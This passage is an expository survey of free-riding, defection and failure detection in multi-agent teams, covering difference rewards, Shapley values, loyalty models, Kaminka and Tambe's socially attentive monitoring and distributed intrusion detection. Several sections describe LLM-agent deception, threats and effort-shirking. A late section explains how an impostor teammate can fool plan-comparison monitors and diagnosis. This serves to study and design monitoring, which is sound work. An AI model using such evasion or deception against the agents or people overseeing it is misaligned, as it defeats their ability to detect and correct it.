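The definitions disagree about both the free-rider and the saboteur. D gains nothing by blocking B and loses its share of the missing output, so it fails the first condition for defection. If a competitor pays D for the damage, D may meet that condition, but the weights on the members' payoffs can still keep it from counting as a defector. For example, the adversary's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. In a team of two, it gains exactly what its teammate loses, so with equal weights the group's payoff never changes and the adversary can't defect. Giving the adversary's payoff a weight of zero fixes this, but we then have to know who the adversary is.

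A member who leaves a harmful plan is easy to judge if the plan harms the team. In the table, loading the last box would cost D 1 and cause 4 in damage, which the robots would share equally. By stopping, D departs from its role but serves the mission. D is harder to judge if it stops because the boxes are stolen. Suppose D is better off out of the scheme and the team loses its output. If only team members have weights, D defects, but if the boxes' owners count too, it may not. Either way, D knowingly acts against the team's mission, so defection in that sense isn't always wrong.

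When C punishes D, C loses 1 and D loses 2. C hasn't defected, because it loses by punishing. If the punishment then makes D contribute four units that it would otherwise have withheld, C gains 2 from them and ends up 1 ahead. C still hasn't defected, because the group as a whole also ends up ahead. C would defect if it used D's cheating as an excuse to take a charging slot worth 1 to C and 2 to D.

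In the narrow aisle, a fourth robot would deliver nothing extra, so D saves 1 by staying out and nobody loses. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) defines free-riding as cutting one's effort below the level that is best for the group, and for D that level is zero. Withholding effort is therefore free-riding only if the effort would have been worthwhile for the team. A has to determine whether it would have been before it classifies D as a free-rider.

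The payoff definition also implies that nobody can defect when everyone receives the same payoff, because an action that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. A defector needs a private cost or a private goal, which a Dec-POMDP leaves out. Nobody can defect against an equilibrium either, since no player can gain by departing from it alone. If the robots all normally idle, D doesn't defect by idling when A takes that behavior as the reference profile, but it may well defect when A uses the agreed plan instead. The weights are also open to dispute. If D's payoff counted three times as much as anyone else's, its gain of 0.5 would balance the others' loss of 1.5, and D could always excuse itself by claiming that its battery matters more.

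A member can meet both conditions without being greedy or hostile. Say C and D can earn 4 each by lifting a heavy crate together. If only one of them goes to the crate, it earns 1, and the other earns 3 by carrying small boxes in an empty aisle. If both carry small boxes, they earn 2 each. D expects to earn more from small boxes if it thinks the probability $p$ that C will go to the crate is below one half. The pair's expected total is 4 if D carries small boxes and $4 + 4p$ if D goes to the crate. So D defects whenever $p$ is above zero and below one half, although it may only have doubted that C would come, and a message from C might have changed its choice.

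### Measuring what a member contributed

To apply the second condition, A has to compare what the team earned with what it would have earned if D had acted differently. *Difference rewards* turn this comparison into a score for each member:

$$\Delta_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i).$$

A member's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that member had taken a default action, often doing nothing. Suppose robot D delivers 6 boxes and three other robots deliver 20 each, for a total of 66. If the default is doing nothing and the others would still have delivered 60 boxes, D's difference reward is 66 − 60 = 6. But if D held up robot B by stopping in the aisle, the others might have delivered 63 boxes without D, which would make its difference reward 66 − 63 = 3. If the default is instead to deliver 20 boxes like the others, D's difference reward is 66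 − 80 = −14. The score therefore depends on the choice of default and on a model of what would have happened under it.

Difference rewards can remove the incentive to free-ride. The default term doesn't depend on what member $i$ does, so if member $i$ receives its difference reward, it gains the full 2 from a unit of effort that costs it 1. Whoever calculates these rewards has to know what each member did, so this doesn't contradict Holmstrom.

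Difference rewards can be badly misleading when members duplicate each other's work. Suppose robots A and B both hold open a fire door that either could hold alone, and an open door earns the team 10. If A had done nothing, the team would still have earned 10, so A's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0, and so is B's. A monitor that relied on these rewards would score both robots as contributing nothing, yet the team would lose 10 if both left. If only A leaves, B's difference reward rises to 10.

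The *Shapley value*, which takes its name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, handles this case better. It imagines the members joining the team one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds on joining. For a team $N$ of $n$ members,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is what the members in $S$ would earn without the rest. If A joins before B, A adds 10 and B adds nothing, and in the other order B adds 10 and A adds nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 5. Now let C stand beside them without touching the door. C adds nothing in any of the six possible orders, so its value is 0, while A and B keep their 5. The difference reward is 0 for all three robots and can't separate the redundant helpers from the idler.

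However, the Shapley value requires a reward for every possible subset of the team. A team of four robots has 16 subsets, and a team of 20 has more than a million. Most of these smaller teams will never have worked together, so their rewards have to be simulated or estimated.

Neither measure separates a broken D from a lazy one, and the delivery counts don't either. If D is on standby, it scores zero in any hour when nothing fails. Suppose another robot breaks down in one hour out of ten, and D then delivers 20 boxes in its place. D contributes 2 boxes an hour on average, but A won't see this by scoring a single hour without a breakdown.

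### Low effort without a motive

In cooperative reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error from a shared reward, and sometimes one of them ends up doing almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They attribute it to partial observability, meaning each agent sees only part of the situation.

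*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one way free-riding can arise. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent may stop exploring because its exploration hurts the first agent's performance. For example, suppose A has learned to carry boxes while D still moves at random. When D bumps into A, fewer boxes arrive and the common reward falls, so D learns to stay in a corner and never discovers that it could have carried boxes too.

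If A delivers a box while D is standing still, D also receives the reward and may wrongly learn that standing still earns points. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that learning agents generally have trouble telling a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment.

A lazy agent doesn't necessarily benefit from its laziness. If the reward doesn't penalize effort, D gains nothing by staying in its corner, and since everyone receives the same payoff, it can't defect by the payoff definition. D has simply learned a poor policy, whereas a free-rider holds back effort for its own benefit. A monitor that looked for a selfish motive in D would therefore find none.

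The remedies change how agents learn from the reward. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to split the value of the team's situation into a part for each agent. This gave better results, particularly when the agents also shared network weights, had information about their roles and could pass information to each other. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, estimated whether each agent's observations were causally related to the team's reward and penalised agents whose observations were not. Both the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities improved. This test might wrongly flag a robot on standby, since its observations have little to do with the reward until something breaks.

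### Loyalty as a number

People often work harder for a team than pure self-interest would predict. Yu and Pant explain this with a loyalty parameter, which they also apply to teams of software agents. In their model the team produces $Q = \omega\,(\sum_j a_j)^\beta$, where $a_j$ is member $j$'s effort, $\omega$ is the team's productivity and $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes returns diminish. The members share $Q$ equally, and each unit of effort costs $c$. A member with loyalty $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1 maximises

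$$U_i = \frac{Q}{n} - c\,(1 - \phi_C\theta_i)\,a_i + \phi_B\theta_i \sum_{j \neq i}\left(\frac{Q}{n} - c\,a_j\right).$$

Loyalty makes effort feel less burdensome to a team member, by an amount that depends on $\phi_C$. It also makes the member count part of its teammates' payoffs as its own, in proportion to $\phi_B$. By default, $\phi_C = 0.3$ and $\phi_B = 0.8$.

We can apply the same preferences to the four-member example. The member's own share of a unit is 0.5, and the other three gain 1.5, of which it counts $0.8\theta$. It contributes if

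$$0.5 + 1.2\,\theta \ge 1 - 0.3\,\theta,$$

which means that $\theta$ has to be at least one third.

The same calculation shows why A can't infer D's loyalty from D's effort. A robot with loyalty 0.5 and a worn motor that raises the cost of a unit to 1.5 counts the benefit as 1.1 and the cost as 1.275, so it free-rides by withholding the unit. A less loyal robot, with loyalty 0.4 and a sound motor, counts the benefit as 0.98 and the cost as 0.88, so it contributes. The model also can't describe a saboteur who wants the team to fail, because $\theta$ can't be negative.

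The evidence for the model is weaker than it looks. Across 3,125 combinations of settings, members with loyalty 0.9 put in a median of 15 times as much effort as members with loyalty 0.1. But these results come from solving the model's own equations, so they don't show that real teams behave this way. When Yu and Pant varied all the parameters randomly by up to 15%, more loyalty always meant more effort, but high loyalty more than doubled effort in only 41.1% of 2,000 trials.

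They also compared the model with the history of the Apache web server, a volunteer software project, from 1995 to 2023. The predicted effort for four periods had a correlation of 0.983 with the periods' rank order, from most to least active. Getting four periods in the right order is weak support, especially since the researchers had calibrated the default values of $\phi_B$ and $\phi_C$ on the same project. They inferred one founder's high loyalty partly from the work he had done, so his loyalty can't independently explain that work.

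One of Yu and Pant's worked examples is wrong. It has six purely selfish members, with $\omega = 30$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $c = 1$, and gives their effort as about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 10. The printed formula gives about 65, but it omits a division by the number of members. Correcting this gives about 11, which is above the maximum, so the selfish members in this example would work as hard as they could. Yu and Pant also overstate Holmstrom's result when they describe it as universal shirking. The theorem shows that members won't all choose the efficient level of effort, but they may still put in a good deal of effort.

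For human teams, they propose estimating loyalty from time on the team (30%), social integration (35%), how critical the person's role is (20%) and expressed commitment (15%). This might help a manager spot people who feel detached, but it would be a poor test for impostors, because a patient impostor could score well on all four.

### Six kinds of uncooperative behaviour

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes six types of uncooperative behaviour in teams of language-model agents. It presents all six as ways for an agent to gain at the group's expense, but not all of them meet the payoff definition. In the paper's simulations, one uncooperative agent among four could ruin a shared resource within a few rounds.

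| Type | What the agent does | Defection by payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share of a common resource | Yes, if overuse lowers the total |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises that it plans to break | If it gains and the group loses when it breaks them |
| Threat | Threatens others to make them give something up | If it gains and the total falls |
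| Punishment | Imposes costs on rule-breakers or competitors, even at its own expense | Usually not |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early so that the others have to accept worse terms | If the total falls |
| Panic buying | Takes early because it fears that the others will | Often, given what it expects the others to do |

Whether an agent is defecting depends largely on whether it reduces the total or only takes a larger share. If D threatens B into giving up a charging slot that both would use equally well, D gains exactly what B loses, so with equal weights this isn't a defection, though it may be unfair. Greedy fishing does reduce the total when it removes fish that would have bred. Moving first might even increase the total if the first agent can make better use of the resource.

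Punishment is the worst fit because, as described, it can hurt the agent as well as its target. An agent that hurts itself fails the condition of personal gain unless the punishment benefits the agent later. Panic buying resembles the heavy crate case, since the agent acts out of doubt about the others and might have cooperated if it had trusted them. Deception comes closest to knowingly acting against the mission, since an agent that promises to respect a fishing limit while planning to exceed it evidently knows what the others expect.

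None of the types consists of withholding effort, so this classification does not cover a D that saves its battery. Language-model agents could free-ride too. Yu and Pant suggest that an agent might use fewer reasoning steps, pass its work on to others, or approve a teammate's code after barely looking at it.

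## Detecting that a teammate follows a different plan

Robot A seldom knows enough about costs and payoffs to decide whether D is free-riding or defecting. It can more easily determine whether D is still following the same plan as the rest of the team. Kaminka and Tambe developed a method for this, *socially attentive monitoring*, in the late 1990s because their simulated helicopter pilots kept failing in ways that nobody had foreseen.

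The pilots flew in ModSAF, a battlefield simulation built for military training. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports from ModSAF and from simulated soccer, and by their preliminary count at least 30% of the failures involved a breakdown of teamwork. The agents did not notice that anything was wrong in any of the reported cases. Each took its teammates' silence to mean that they were all still working together. Constant radio contact was impractical, and in some cases the radio itself had failed.

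One of these failures, the attacker that missed its landing point, illustrates the method. Both attackers should have landed at this way-point, a set position on the route, and waited while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. Kaminka and Tambe (1998) point out in *What is Wrong With Us?* that the attacker that flew on had seen the other one land, but its program did not use this information.

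### What the monitor compares

Socially attentive monitoring checks only how agents stand in relation to each other, such as whether the cars in a convoy are all heading in the same direction. This is often easier than checking whether they are heading for the right town, because a driver can do it without knowing the way. But she won't notice if the whole convoy takes the wrong road.

A monitoring system of this kind has four components:

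- a knowledge base of the relationships that should hold between the agents;
- a modelling component, which works out what each agent is doing from its actions or messages;
- a detection component, which compares the actual relationships with the ones that should hold;
- a diagnosis component, which looks for an explanation of any difference so that the agents can recover.

The most important relationship is teamwork, which requires all members to follow the same team plan at the same time. Kaminka and Tambe took this requirement from joint intentions and STEAM. The pilots already used STEAM to decide how to behave, and the monitor checks their behavior against it.

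### From actions to a picture of the team

Each pilot's plans form a tree, with "execute the mission" at the top, plans such as "fly the route" and "wait at the way-point" below it, and ways of flying at the bottom. At any moment a pilot follows one path from top to bottom. The plans near the top are team plans, which everyone must share, and each pilot chooses the lower ones to suit its role. Every plan has conditions for starting and ending it.

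The monitor keeps a copy of the tree for each teammate and marks every path that fits what the teammate is doing. Often more than one does. The pilots' four main team plans look like this from outside:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| F, fly the route | Fly | Flies |
| W, wait at the way-point | Land | Flies ahead |
| H, halt on orders from headquarters | Land | Lands |
| J, join the scout | Fly | Lands |

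A scout in the air may be following F or W, and an attacker on the ground may be following W or H. If both attackers have landed and the scout is flying, an outsider has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses about the team. Ten agents with two candidate plans each give 1,024 hypotheses, so the program stores only the 20 individual candidates and combines them when necessary.

The monitor could ask its teammates what they are doing instead. Kaminka and Tambe, in *Social Comparison for Failure Detection and Recovery*, give a rule for choosing. Let $c_w$ be the cost of watching, $r_w$ the probability that watching gives the right answer, $c_a$ and $r_a$ the same quantities for asking, and $e$ the cost of a mistake. The monitor should watch if

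$$c_w + (1 - r_w)\,e < c_a + (1 - r_a)\,e.$$

Suppose robot A loses 1 point by watching D and gets the right answer 80% of the time, or loses 4 points by asking and gets it 95% of the time. If the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, A's expected loss is 1 + 2 = 3 points for watching and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 points for asking, so A should watch. If the penalty is 30 points, the expected losses are 7 and 5.5 points, so A should ask.

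The monitor looks for disagreement by comparing the agents' trees level by level from the top. If everyone is executing the mission, the monitor moves down a level. If one pilot is on F and another on W, it has found a failure of teamwork and stops. If it reaches the individual plans without finding a difference, it reports no failure, because pilots with different roles may well choose different individual plans.

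The different team hypotheses may give different answers, so the monitor has to choose one. It ranks them by *coherence*:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of distinct plans}}.$$

For three pilots, the hypothesis that all follow W has a coherence of 3. If two follow W and one follows H, the coherence is 3/2, and if all three follow different plans, it is 1. The monitor picks the most coherent hypothesis and breaks ties at random. Kaminka and Tambe reason that the agents are trying to work together, so even when they fail, they probably agree more often than they disagree. Engineers who diagnose machines use a similar rule when they prefer the explanation with the fewest faults.

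### The missed way-point in eight cases

Each of the three pilots either detects the way-point and switches from F to W, or misses it and stays on F, which makes eight cases. Kaminka and Tambe ran all eight with different monitors and different ways of choosing a hypothesis. In the table, each group of letters gives the plans of attacker 1, attacker 2 and the scout, in that order.

| Case | Actual plans | Attacker 1 picks the most coherent | Attacker 1 picks the least coherent | Scout picks the most coherent |
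|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WWW | WWW, no alarm | WHF, false alarm | WWW, no alarm |
| 2 | FWW | FWF, alarm | FHW, alarm | FWW, alarm |
| 3 | WFW | WFW, alarm | WFF, alarm | WFW, alarm |
| 4 | FFW | FFF, missed | FFW, alarm | FFW, alarm |
| 5 | WWF | WWW, missed | WHF, alarm | HHF, alarm |
| 6 | FWF | FWF, alarm | FHW, alarm | FHF, alarm |
| 7 | WFF | WFF, alarm | WFF, alarm | HFF, alarm |
| 8 | FFF | FFF, no alarm | FFW, false alarm | FFF, no alarm |

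Case 2 is the original failure. Attacker 1 knows that it is following F and sees attacker 2 land, which doesn't fit F. It wrongly concludes that the scout is also following F, but it is right that the team has split. The monitor can therefore detect a disagreement without knowing exactly what everyone is doing.

In case 4 both attackers miss the way-point and only the scout detects it. The scout flies on, as it would under either plan, so attacker 1 assumes that the scout is still on F and notices nothing. In case 5 both attackers detect the way-point and are on the ground, but the scout has missed it. Attacker 1 again wrongly assumes that the scout is following the same plan.

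In case 8 all three miss the way-point. The mission is going badly, but the pilots agree, so there is no disagreement to detect.

### Why one monitor can't have both guarantees

A detector is *sound* if it never gives a false alarm and *complete* if it never misses a disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe proved that the pattern in the table holds whenever the team is simple, meaning that no sub-team has its own team plan, and an agent's real plan is always among the candidates the monitor considers.

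Detection is sound, meaning it raises no false alarms, if the monitor picks the most coherent hypothesis. Suppose every member follows plan $P$. One of the monitor's hypotheses is then that they all follow $P$, and no other hypothesis is more coherent. The monitor picks either this one or an equally coherent one in which they all follow some other plan. The members share a plan under both hypotheses, so the monitor raises no alarm.

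If the monitor picks the least coherent hypothesis, detection is complete. When two members follow different plans, the true hypothesis contains at least two plans. The least coherent hypothesis contains at least as many, so the monitor raises the alarm. This choice also causes the false alarms in cases 1 and 8, and a team that mostly works well would get many of them.

No deterministic rule that uses only coherence is both sound and complete. Suppose the monitor follows $P_1$ and its teammate's actions fit $P_1$ and $P_2$ equally well. The monitor has the same two hypotheses, $(P_1, P_1)$ and $(P_1, P_2)$, whichever plan the teammate follows. A deterministic rule picks the same one in both cases, so it either misses a real disagreement or reports a false one. Picking at random wouldn't help, since the monitor would be right only by luck. It needs more information, such as an answer from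 the teammate.

A single monitor can at least tell when it needs to check for a disagreement if it keeps both the most coherent and the least coherent hypothesis. If the most coherent one contains a disagreement, the disagreement is real, and if the least coherent one contains none, there is none. The monitor has to check only when the least coherent hypothesis contains a disagreement and the most coherent one doesn't. In the eight cases, attacker 1 would have to check cases 1, 4, 5 and 8. If it used only the least coherent hypothesis, it would have to check all eight, because that hypothesis always contains a disagreement.

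A real disagreement may still be too short to matter. Kaminka and Tambe wrote another program that reviewed finished soccer games and measured how long a group of players took to agree again after one of them switched plans. In games of 6,000 time steps, the players around the goal in their 1997 team took an average of 32.8 steps without communication and 5.8 with it. In the 1998 team, whose players were better at following the game for themselves, they took 13.3 and 3.7 steps. Even cooperative players who can talk to each other disagree briefly when the plan changes, so a monitor shouldn't treat every real disagreement as a sign of trouble.

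### Key agents

The last column of the table has no errors. The scout catches cases 4 and 5, which attacker 1 misses, because the scout watches the attackers, and an attacker's behaviour shows whether it is following F or W. This suggests that all team members should monitor each other.

To say when this works, let $M(A, B/P)$ be the set of plans that fit what A sees when B follows $P$. B is a *key agent* for the plans $P_1$ and $P_2$ if, for any monitor A,

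$$M(A, B/P_1) \cap M(A, B/P_2) = \emptyset.$$

Anyone who watches B can tell the two plans apart. The attackers are key agents for F and W because they fly under F and land under W. They aren't key agents for W and H, because they land under both, but the scout is a key agent for that pair.

Kaminka and Tambe's main theorem concerns a team with at least one key agent for every pair of its plans. If all members watch the key agents and pick the most coherent hypothesis, detection is sound and complete. Soundness follows from the result for a single monitor. For completeness, suppose that some members follow $P_1$ and others $P_2$, and let K be the key agent for this pair. If K follows one of these plans, its actions don't fit the other, so the members following the other plan notice. If K follows a third plan, its actions can fit at most one of $P_1$ and $P_2$, so at least one group notices.

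The helicopter team meets the condition, because any two of its four plans differ in what the attackers do or in what the scout does. A team with fewer plans could watch fewer teammates. If the pilots used only F and W, they could all watch just attacker 1. If attacker 2 then missed the way-point, its teammates wouldn't know, but attacker 2 would see attacker 1 land and realize that they were following different plans.

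When no key agent exists for a pair of plans, two members can follow different plans while each believes that the other is following the same one. A designer can look for such pairs in advance and require the agents to send a message at those points. Kaminka and Tambe also suggest that an agent could work out how its own actions look to its teammates and detect the risky moments as they arise.

The storeroom team could easily have this problem. Suppose the robots have switched from moving urgent boxes to moving all the boxes, and D has missed the message. If every robot still carries urgent boxes first, the two plans look identical, and no robot can detect the mismatch until the urgent boxes run out. The designer could prevent this by having C start on the ordinary boxes as soon as the plan changes, which makes C a key agent. When D sees C carry an ordinary box, it can tell that C is following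 a different plan. If C missed the message instead, the others can see that it is still carrying urgent boxes.

The guarantee holds only if every member can see the key agents, which is a strong requirement in a building full of shelves.

### When the monitor is the one that is wrong

A monitor knows its own plan with certainty, so $M(A, A/P) = \{P\}$ in the notation above, but it has to guess its teammates' plans. In the example, this knowledge leaves an attacker with four hypotheses, while an outsider has eight. The monitor can also compare what it infers about its teammates' plans with its own plan. In the storeroom, D could discover the disagreement because it knew it was carrying only urgent boxes.

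A difference between two plans doesn't show which is right, so the attacker that flew past the way-point still has to decide whether it or its teammate made the mistake. In *Social Comparison for Failure Detection and Recovery*, Kaminka and Tambe suggest that the monitor could side with the majority, which worked fairly well in their initial tests. This would fail in case 4, because two attackers with broken sensors would outvote the scout. They also suggest a bias based on the monitor's self-confidence, so that it would tend to blame itself when its confidence is low and its teammate when its confidence is high.

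In *What is Wrong With Us?*, Kaminka and Tambe instead decide which agent is right by assuming that a sensor may fail to detect a way-point but never reports one that isn't there. An agent that has detected the way-point must therefore be right. The attacker that missed it adopts its teammate's belief, which makes its program switch to W, and it lands.

In that paper's experiments, only one of the three pilots ran the monitor, an attacker in half the runs and the scout in the other half. At least one pilot missed the way-point in 14 of the 16 runs. The monitor detected 11 of these failures and explained 9, and the pilots recovered in all 9. It missed two because all three pilots had failed together, which left no difference to detect. The third miss was case 4, with an attacker as the monitor. (The attacker did detect case 5, which the table above lists as missed, but these experiments used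 an older plan-recognition program.) Checks that relied only on a pilot's own way-point sensor would have detected none of the 14. The monitor added only about 60 rules to the roughly 1,200 that made up a pilot.

Copying a teammate would have worked less well. A scout that missed the way-point and copied the attackers would land beside them, and all three would wait for a scout. By comparing plans, the scout can infer that the team has reached the way-point and then do its own job of flying ahead. Copying can also spread errors, since an attacker that had landed correctly would take off again to follow one that hadn't.

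When several agents correct themselves at once, they may still disagree afterward. Kaminka and Tambe warn in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* that agent A might adopt B's plan while B adopts A's.

### Finding the beliefs that differ

To recover, the agents need to know why they are on different plans. Kaminka and Tambe diagnose this by inferring each agent's beliefs from the conditions for starting and ending its plan. If an agent hasn't ended a plan, it presumably believes that none of the conditions for ending the plan hold. If it has just started a plan, it presumably believes the conditions for starting it hold.

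Take the attacker that missed the way-point. A pilot ends F when it sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt. The attacker is still on F and knows that it believes none of these things:

$$B_1 = \{\neg\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{Enemy},\ \neg\text{HaltOrder}\}.$$

Its teammate seems to have started W, which requires a way-point, and hasn't ended it, which would require a message from the scout:

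$$B_2 = \{\text{WayPoint},\ \neg\text{ScoutMessage}\}.$$

The two sets contradict each other only on whether the team has reached the way-point, and this contradiction is the diagnosis. The attacker can adopt its teammate's belief or raise the disagreement with the teammate.

The same reasoning can uncover facts that nobody has stated. In another run, an enemy shot down the scout, and the pilots who saw it began sending messages about who should replace it. The others didn't understand why and ignored the messages. A monitor can infer that teammates who are replanning must believe the current plan has become impossible. While the team is waiting for the scout, the plan can become impossible only if the scout can't finish its job.

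Diagnosis needs more accurate information than detection does. In one test, the scout found the enemy, called the attackers and landed to wait for them under plan J, but the message never arrived and the attackers stayed on the ground under W. The scout could see that they weren't on J, but W and H fitted their behaviour equally well, and a random choice between them gave H. The scout would therefore have concluded that headquarters had ordered a halt, when it only needed to resend the message. In Kaminka and Tambe's experiments, diagnosis failed every time the monitor had chosen the wrong hypothesis.

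Even with the right hypothesis, there may be several explanations, because a plan can start or end for more than one reason. An agent's reason for starting a plan may also no longer apply later, so the monitor has to recognize a new plan almost as soon as it begins.

### Diagnosis in large teams

Kalech and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, say that this kind of diagnosis often fails, and their algorithms solve the same examples by letting the agents communicate. They illustrate the problem with four robots carrying a table. When one puts its end down, the others see at once that something is wrong, but they still have to find out that it believes the table has reached its destination. Kalech and Kaminka found that the team sends far fewer messages if one agent does most of the diagnosis. For detection, however, the team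 can save messages by having every agent watch.

They compared two ways of collecting the beliefs. In *reporting*, every agent sends its beliefs to the agent in charge. In *querying*, the agent in charge first infers what it can from the others' behaviour and asks only about the rest. Suppose a robot stops carrying if its aisle is blocked or its battery is low. If D has stopped and answers that its battery is fine, A can infer, without asking, that D believes the aisle is blocked.

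Kalech and Kaminka (2008), in *Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, give message counts for the helicopter simulation. In a team of fewer than 20 agents, reporting took 70 messages and querying took 30. With 150 agents, reporting took 460 and querying took 160. Querying needs only about one message per agent, but the time needed to work out every combination of beliefs that could explain an agent's behaviour grows exponentially with the number of beliefs.

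Their solution is to group agents that have the same role and follow the same plan. The agent in charge asks each teammate which plan it is following, then questions one representative from each group and applies the answers to the rest of the group. A team with two roles and four possible plans has at most eight groups, whether it has 20 members or 150. In the helicopter simulation, with teams of up to 150, grouping took fewer messages than querying, and computing time grew slowly with team size. Grouping helps less when a team has many roles and plans. In an artificial test with nine of each, there could be 81 groups, and querying was faster for teams of up to about 130 agents.

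Grouping assumes that agents with the same role and plan have the same beliefs. This isn't always true, since one robot may have stopped because of a blocked aisle and another because of a low battery. Kalech and Kaminka think such cases are rare, and none came up in their experiments.

Once the agents know which beliefs conflict, they still have to decide who is wrong. Kalech and Kaminka suggest counting how many teammates contradict each agent, reasoning that an agent with more contradictions is more likely to be mistaken. Like a majority vote, this method counts against an agent that is right because it alone observed something.

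### Following the plan without doing the work

A robot that rests to save its battery may still agree with its teammates about the team plan. D accepts that the team is moving all the boxes and that it is a carrier, but it rests in an aisle. Comparing team plans shows no difference between D and the others, because the comparison does not include individual plans.

Kaminka and Tambe have a separate test that compares agents with the same role. They used it for a helicopter that stayed hovering over its base while the others left on the mission. All the pilots were following the same team plan, but this helicopter's pilot had misread its instructions and chosen a different way of flying. When it compared itself with a teammate in the same role, it found that the two were doing very different things.

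In the storeroom, A could compare D with B and C, which are also carriers. If D rests while they carry, A has a reason to look more closely. If D is on standby, it has a different role, so A shouldn't compare it with the carriers. This test gives no guarantees, because two carriers may have good reasons to act differently. The designer has to decide for each job how much difference is too much.

Sometimes agents are supposed to follow different plans. When the helicopters attack, for example, they take turns rising from behind a hill, and it is a failure if two are in the air at once. The monitor then looks for matches instead of differences. This reverses the results for a single monitor, so the least coherent hypothesis gives no false alarms and the most coherent one misses no failures. The theorem about key agents doesn't apply here, because it depends on finding differences.

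### The assumption that everyone is trying to cooperate

All these methods assume that every team member wants the team to succeed. Kaminka and Tambe knew that a hostile agent might deceive the monitor, so they compared an agent only with its teammates, whom they assumed to be non-hostile. Kalech and Kaminka likewise assume that agents answer questions truthfully. These assumptions are reasonable for pilots with bad sensors, but they fail when a teammate is an impostor.

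Suppose the scout secretly works for the enemy and follows plan X, which is to fly ahead and give away the attackers' position. The attackers see it fly ahead, as plan W requires. If X isn't among the plans they consider, they can't suspect that the scout is following it. If they add X to the list, the most coherent hypothesis is still that all three are following W, so they conclude that the scout is loyal. If they switch to the least coherent hypothesis, they will suspect every scout that flies ahead, including the honest ones.

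Key agents don't solve this either. The scout is a key agent for W and X only if its behaviour looks different under the two plans, and an impostor can choose actions that fit W. An attacker could be a key agent if X gave it something visibly different to do. But then only the impostor, which is following X, would notice the disagreement, and it already knows about it.

An impostor can also exploit the rule that lets a monitoring pilot correct itself when its own sensor fails. Suppose attacker 2 is the impostor and lands several miles before the way-point. Attacker 1 sees it land, infers that they have reached the way-point and that its own sensor has failed, and lands too, in the wrong place.

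Diagnosis has a similar limitation, because it explains disagreements only by agents' beliefs and ignores their goals. If D works for a competitor and leaves the ordinary boxes behind, A will conclude that D missed the message and send it again. D can thank A for the reminder, carry one ordinary box past A, and go back to delaying the job.

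## Detecting behaviour that a model of the teammate did not predict

A monitor that compares plans can't detect that a teammate is following a plan that isn't on its list. A monitor with a model of how a loyal teammate acts doesn't need to list disloyal plans. It looks for conduct that the model didn't predict, whatever the reason for it. A designer can write this model as a set of rules, or the monitor can learn it by watching the team work.

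### Checking a neighbour against known rules

Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues, in *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, took the first approach with vehicles on a simulated two-lane highway. All the vehicles share these rules:

- drive at full speed in the right-hand lane if it is free;
- behind a slower vehicle, move to the left lane if it is free, and otherwise slow down;
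- return to the right lane as soon as it is free.

The correct action for a vehicle depends on the vehicles around it, and the monitor may not detect all of them. When a vehicle does something odd, the monitor checks whether hidden vehicles would make the action correct. It starts by assuming that there are none and adds them one at a time, up to the number that would fit in the space it can't observe. If no number explains the action, the monitor classifies the vehicle as faulty.

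In the worked example, the monitor drives behind vehicle 1 and can't see the road ahead of it.

1. Vehicle 1 drives fast in the right lane. This is correct on an empty road, so the monitor doesn't need to assume a hidden vehicle.
2. Vehicle 1 moves left. This would break the rules on an empty road, but a slow vehicle hidden ahead would explain it. The monitor assumes that there is one and still counts vehicle 1 as correct.
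3. Vehicle 1 stays in the left lane at full speed, although the monitor detects that the right lane beside it is free. The rules now require it to move back, with or without a hidden vehicle, so the monitor judges it faulty.

*Consensus–based Distributed Intrusion Detection for Multi–Robot Systems*, by Fagiolini, Pellinacci and colleagues, gives the monitor four possible verdicts on a robot. If the monitor can see the robot's whole neighbourhood, the verdict is "cooperative" or "noncooperative". If it can see only part of the neighbourhood, the verdict is "uncertain" as long as some unseen neighbour could explain the robot's motion, and "noncooperative" once none could. If it can't see the robot at all, the verdict is "unknown".

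Monitors with a partial view will often be uncertain whether a teammate is following the rules. They exchange their evidence, including where a hidden robot would have to be, because exchanging verdicts wouldn't help if they were all uncertain. Each monitor then keeps only the possibilities that fit everyone's evidence. Suppose the storeroom robots must give way to traffic from the right, and D stops at a crossing. A can't see the aisle to D's right, so it infers that another robot must be there if D is obeying the rule. B can see that the aisle is empty. No possibility in which D is obeying the rule fits both pieces of evidence, so A and B agree that D isn't following the rules.

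Fagiolini and colleagues proved that the monitors reach the same verdict as a single observer with all their evidence, as long as messages can pass between any two of them, directly or through others. The monitors need at most as many rounds of messages as there are links between the two that are furthest apart. In a simulation, four monitors took three rounds. The combined evidence is sometimes still inconclusive. Fagiolini, Babboni and Bicchi (2009), in *Dynamic Distributed Intrusion Detection for Secure Multi–Robot Systems*, improved detection by letting monitors combine observations from different moments.

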